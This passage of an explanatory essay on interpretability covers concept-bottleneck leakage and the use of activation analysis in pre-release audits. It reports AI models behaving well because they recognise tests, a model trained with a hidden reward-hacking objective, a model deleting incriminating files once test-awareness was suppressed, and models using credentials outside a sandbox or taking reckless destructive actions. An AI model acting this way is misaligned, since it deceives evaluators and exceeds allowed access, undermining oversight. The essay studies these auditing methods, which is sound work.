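The second part can now learn that a slight trace of "three" means even and a slight trace of "four" means odd, although 3 is odd and 4 is even. The concept predictions are nearly perfect and the answers are right, but the concept names give the wrong explanation of how the model reached those answers.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example of leakage, in which a model recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the model's answers worse. The paper measures it by comparing the learned concept values with the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the learned values predict the answer better than the true ones, they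 must contain extra information.

In theory, a bottleneck with enough concepts can give accurate answers even if every name on it is meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers images that a network has turned into lists of d numbers, from which weighted sums can tell the classes apart. It proves that if we replace the concepts with random directions, the classes very probably remain separable once there are on the order of d directions. Weighted sums can then recover the original numbers, as with the rotated code for cat and dog.

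The paper addresses this by arranging the decisions in a tree, with separate concepts at each branching point. With m branching points, the number of random concepts needed rises by a factor of m. For 500 numbers per image and 20 branching points, that number rises from on the order of 500 to 10,000. This makes it harder for a model to succeed with meaningless concepts, but it doesn't prove that a particular concept means what its name suggests.

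A simpler remedy is to round each value to zero or one before the second part of the model receives it. In the table above, both digits would become (0, 0), and the leak would disappear. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way of limiting the information. Rounding also makes the model less accurate if the listed concepts aren't sufficient for the task, and here they aren't sufficient to tell the 8 from the 9.

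Some designers avoid that loss by letting extra information bypass the named layer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a bypass as another form of leakage. A bypass is visible in the design, so no one has to assume that the named concepts are the whole explanation. Leakage within a concept's value is harder to notice because it looks just like the model's confidence in that concept.

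### Finding parts, checking labels and following the whole

We can compare the symbolic systems and the trained networks on the same three points.

| | Symbolic rules | Weight-sparse transformers | Concept bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we find the parts? | Yes, people wrote each rule separately | Yes, for a chosen task, after removing what it doesn't need | Yes, in the named layer, but the part before it can be an ordinary network |
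| Are the labels right? | They fit the intended use but can suggest knowledge the program lacks | Researchers assign them afterwards and can test them | Training matches them to examples, but the values can carry other information |
| Can a person follow the whole? | One chain of reasoning, but not thousands of interacting rules | One simple task, but not the whole model | The step from concepts to answer, but not how the model gets the concepts |

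On the first point, the symbolic systems have a clear advantage. Nobody had to run an experiment to find rule 37. People also wrote the rules, so Clancey could ask a physician why the tetracycline rule was there, even if the answer came slowly. No one can tell researchers why a trained network has a particular weight, so they have to work out from experiments what it contributes.

The advantage is less clear for labels. Programmers choose a rule's words before the program runs, and readers tend to assume they are accurate. Gao and colleagues had no names chosen in advance, so they had to justify their labels by testing the parts. Concept bottlenecks are in between, because people choose the names in advance but training can make the named units represent something else. As with labels for neurons, the best check in all three cases is whether the label predicts new behaviour, especially mistakes.

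None of these designs has made a large system easy to follow as a whole. Each of XCON's rules was readable by itself, but the number of rules and their effects on one another made the system hard to follow. A sparse transformer with millions of remaining weights could have the same problem even if researchers could explain every weight. It might still be easier to repair than an ordinary network, as XCON was in its early years. Researchers could test whether readable circuits help people by repeating the apartment experiment, showing the circuit to only half the participants and comparing how many of the model's mistakes each group catches.

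## Use of interpretability in audits of released models

Before a company releases a model, someone has to judge whether it is safe to use. Auditors mostly test how the model behaves, but some developers now examine its activations as well. The added benefit of examining activations is easiest to judge in a case where someone already knew what the auditors should find.

### An audit with a known answer

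In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective it did not disclose when asked, then had four teams try to find out what was wrong with it. The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a set of separate habits.

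The teams had three days and knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The features found by an autoencoder can help an auditor connect an odd habit with its source. If the same feature is active when the model adds chocolate to a recipe and when it reads about reward models, the auditor has a lead that the recipe alone wouldn't provide. But the training data described the mistakes outright, so an ordinary text search could produce the same lead. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the fourth team had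 neither, we can't tell from the contest how much the features helped. To find out, researchers would have to give some teams only the data and others only the weights.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports the model's abilities and safety test results. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what Anthropic called an initial effort to audit a leading model by analysing its internal representations.

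The audit addressed the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in behavioural tests because it recognised them as tests, and might behave worse in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Sometimes it wrote that a scenario looked like a test, but it could also recognise one without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* compares relying on the model's remarks to expecting students to tell the exam supervisor that they are cheating.

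Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the finished one. It gave both versions scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by giving it a chance to delete evidence against itself. The features whose activity grew most included some that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompt, so the growth couldn't come from the model's own remarks about tests. The features' activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

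The researchers then suppressed ten features of this kind, one at a time, along with four directions they had found without the autoencoder. To get one of these directions, they recorded the activations after "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those after "The following is a real scenario". If the activations were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0). Suppressing this direction means subtracting some multiple of it at every token, so (2.5, 4) might become (0.5, 4).

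| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, before suppression | Misaligned actions before suppression | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | From 0 to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength in the first set of scenarios. The model still took no misaligned actions, so the increase didn't come from simply disturbing the model. But even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's, which was about 11 percent in these scenarios and over 40 percent in the sabotage ones. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only part of the newer model's improvement.

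The samples are small, so a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of taking no misaligned action in 100 prompts. In the sabotage scenarios, the increase was one or a few actions in 50 prompts, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

In one example, the model worked for a company that had shared confidential techniques with students, and it had a chance to delete the incriminating files before an inspection. It normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model may have recognised the test when it refused, even though its text didn't show this. Anthropic also considered the possibility that suppression had weakened the model's reasoning.

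Alternatively, the directions may have represented both recognition of tests and ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one also suppressed the other. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the prompts used to find the directions don't mention good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out.

The suppression experiment doesn't measure how much the features matter when nobody interferes with them, so the researchers also used the features' activity to predict which of 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance, so the features explain a small part of the variation in the model's ordinary behaviour.

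Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. When it misbehaved with the directions suppressed, it most often followed harmful instructions or went along with a scenario that invited misconduct, rather than pursuing its own aims. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. That would be less worrying than deliberate deception, but the tests would still make the model look better behaved than it is.

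The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had separately tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could identify evaluations when asked to, and found that it was not especially good at this compared with earlier models. Anthropic concluded that training had made the model's recognition of evaluations more prominent rather than more accurate. AISI's test was behavioural, and Anthropic ran the experiments on the model's activations itself.

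### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to the results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts (the instructions that set up a model for a particular use), and had limited effects on other tests. One explanation Anthropic offered is that Opus 4.6 might be more likely to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. The other is that checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check outside tests.

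The blogger said this should not be hard to test. One way would be to look for the same activity on harmful requests from real users. If the features are normally active there too, the model has the same protection in use as in tests. Another difficulty is that suppression made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had less effect on its unstated recognition of them. Anthropic reported that the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but still modest.

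Anthropic estimated how often Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so. *Section 4a*, a page of online notes on the model's system card, gives the figure as about 29 percent of the transcripts from behavioural audits. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, one of the methods in the card used a version of the model trained to describe in words the activations at a single token. These descriptions can be fabricated, so Anthropic treated a concept as well supported if it kept appearing at different positions. This check is weaker than it seems, because a wrong description inferred from the general subject of a text may recur at every position.

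The notes also describe how Anthropic derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who felt them, then pushed the activations along those directions. Pushing towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and pushing towards negative emotions made such actions rarer. Someone who relied only on the labels would probably have expected the opposite.

Anthropic also periodically sampled training transcripts and used features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) to flag some for people to review (*Section 4b*). This use can tolerate imperfect features because a false alarm wastes only some reading time. Missing a transcript that should have been flagged is worse, but people might not have read it without the features either.

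Internal evidence can sometimes help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching the model which actions are reckless wouldn't solve the problem. But a feature for wrongdoing could be active merely because the situation involves a forbidden action. To show that the model takes the wrongness of an action into account when choosing, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the model's choices change.

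The same caution applies to Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### The newest models

In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at "low". The main alignment result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is also behavioural: the best score so far on an automated audit that puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios.

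Outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but they did not necessarily check this result. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR's summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text, does not assess the model's alignment.

Some of the evidence on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognizes tests comes from outside the company. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in 41.1 percent of samples when the model reasoned at length. This rate doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognized the tests, which the suppression experiments are meant to measure. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish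 reliability across settings". It advised readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on test recognition and the limits of monitoring.

Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, shows why suppression experiments are still needed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested.

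Suspicion could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, since Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 percent while voicing suspicion less often. Suppressing the relevant features in these same scenarios would test this more directly. AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic lists interpretability among its sources of evidence, along with outside testing, monitoring during training and transcript reviews.

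### Showing that a rule is absent

An auditor of a symbolic program can sometimes rule out a problem as well as look for signs of one. Suppose the auditor wants to be sure that an expert system like MYCIN never recommends tetracycline for a seven-year-old. Searching the rules for the drug's name is a start, but rules can combine. One rule might recommend every drug in a certain class, and another might put tetracycline in that class, with neither mentioning children.

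If the program has a fixed list of simple if-then rules, the auditor can check all the combinations together:

1. Set the patient's age to seven and assume every other fact that a user could enter, even if some contradict each other.
2. Treat every condition that requires something to be false as met, unless it concerns the patient's age.
3. Apply every rule whose conditions hold, add its conclusion to the facts, and repeat until nothing new appears.

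If the program never reaches "recommend tetracycline" for this imaginary patient, it can't reach it for any real seven-year-old, because a real patient supplies fewer facts and, under these assumptions, fewer facts can't produce more conclusions. The check can raise false alarms, because it allows impossible patients. A computer could run it on thousands of rules, so it might work even on a system like XCON that nobody could follow as a whole.

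The guarantee has limits. If the program also lists the drug under a brand name, the auditor has to look for that name too. Rules that can call arbitrary programs are harder to audit, because no general method can determine everything those programs might do. Even if the auditor shows that one bad recommendation is absent, the others may still be bad.

### Why a failed search of a network proves less

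A language model's output layer is the nearest thing it has to a rule list, with a separate unit for each token. A developer can block a unit to guarantee that the model never produces that token, though the model might still spell the same word from shorter fragments. Nobody has a complete list to search inside the network, because a dictionary of features can miss concepts.

Even with a good dictionary, auditors can also miss a feature because it appears in a network's activations only when some input brings it out. If a model would deceive people only in a situation that the auditors never tried, the relevant feature might stay inactive throughout the audit. In contrast, auditors can find a rule in a rule-based system's list of rules even if it never applies during a test.

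When Anthropic's researchers compared the early and finished versions of Sonnet 4.5, they found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed. They acknowledged that this didn't rule out deception. Such a comparison is designed to find changes, so it could also miss a feature that was equally active in both versions.

We can calculate how much a failed search should reassure us. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden objective, and d the probability that the search would find it if it existed. If the search finds nothing, and never raises false alarms, the remaining probability is

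p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden objective before the search, and d the probability that the search would find one if it existed. If p is 10 percent and d is 90 percent, finding nothing reduces the probability of a hidden objective to about 1 percent. If d is only 10 percent, finding nothing reduces it only to about 9 percent. For the check on simple rules, d is 1, so the remaining probability is zero. Nobody knows d for a search through a language model's features.

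Planting objectives in models, as Marks and colleagues did, is a way to estimate how reliably auditors find them. But they planted only one objective, and finding it in three of four attempts is weak evidence about how often auditors would find others. The training data also contained documents about the mistakes the model exploited. An objective that arose without such documents might leave fewer traces, so auditors who are good at finding planted objectives could still miss natural ones.

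### Warnings and safety claims

After the work on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recommended that "white-box" audits, which look inside a model, become a standard part of safety tests before release. These audits can be useful without complete dictionaries. The model took no misaligned actions in 100 prompts, but the suppression experiment gave a specific reason to trust that result less. The researchers also learned what to improve, since more realistic scenarios would give the model less to recognise. Behavioural tests can't easily provide this warning, since the model may be behaving well because it recognises the test.

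A sceptic can accept all of this and still object to using the same methods to argue that a model is safe. One sound finding is enough to justify a warning, but a claim of safety holds only if the audit missed nothing important. Anthropic also acknowledged that even a perfect understanding of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in contrived tests wouldn't be enough to predict what it does in the real world. Researchers would need to observe it in realistic, high-stakes situations.

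The sceptic has the stronger argument about safety claims, at least until researchers can estimate how often their searches miss something. The methods can still be used for warnings, where a false alarm mostly wastes time. But the sceptic's argument makes independent checks more important, because the developer chooses which features to suppress, how strongly to suppress them and which results to publish. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, Anthropic adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect it could without making the model incoherent. An outside group would need access to the model's activations to find out how much the results depend on that choice. Ordinary API access doesn't provide them, though it is enough to test what a model can do.
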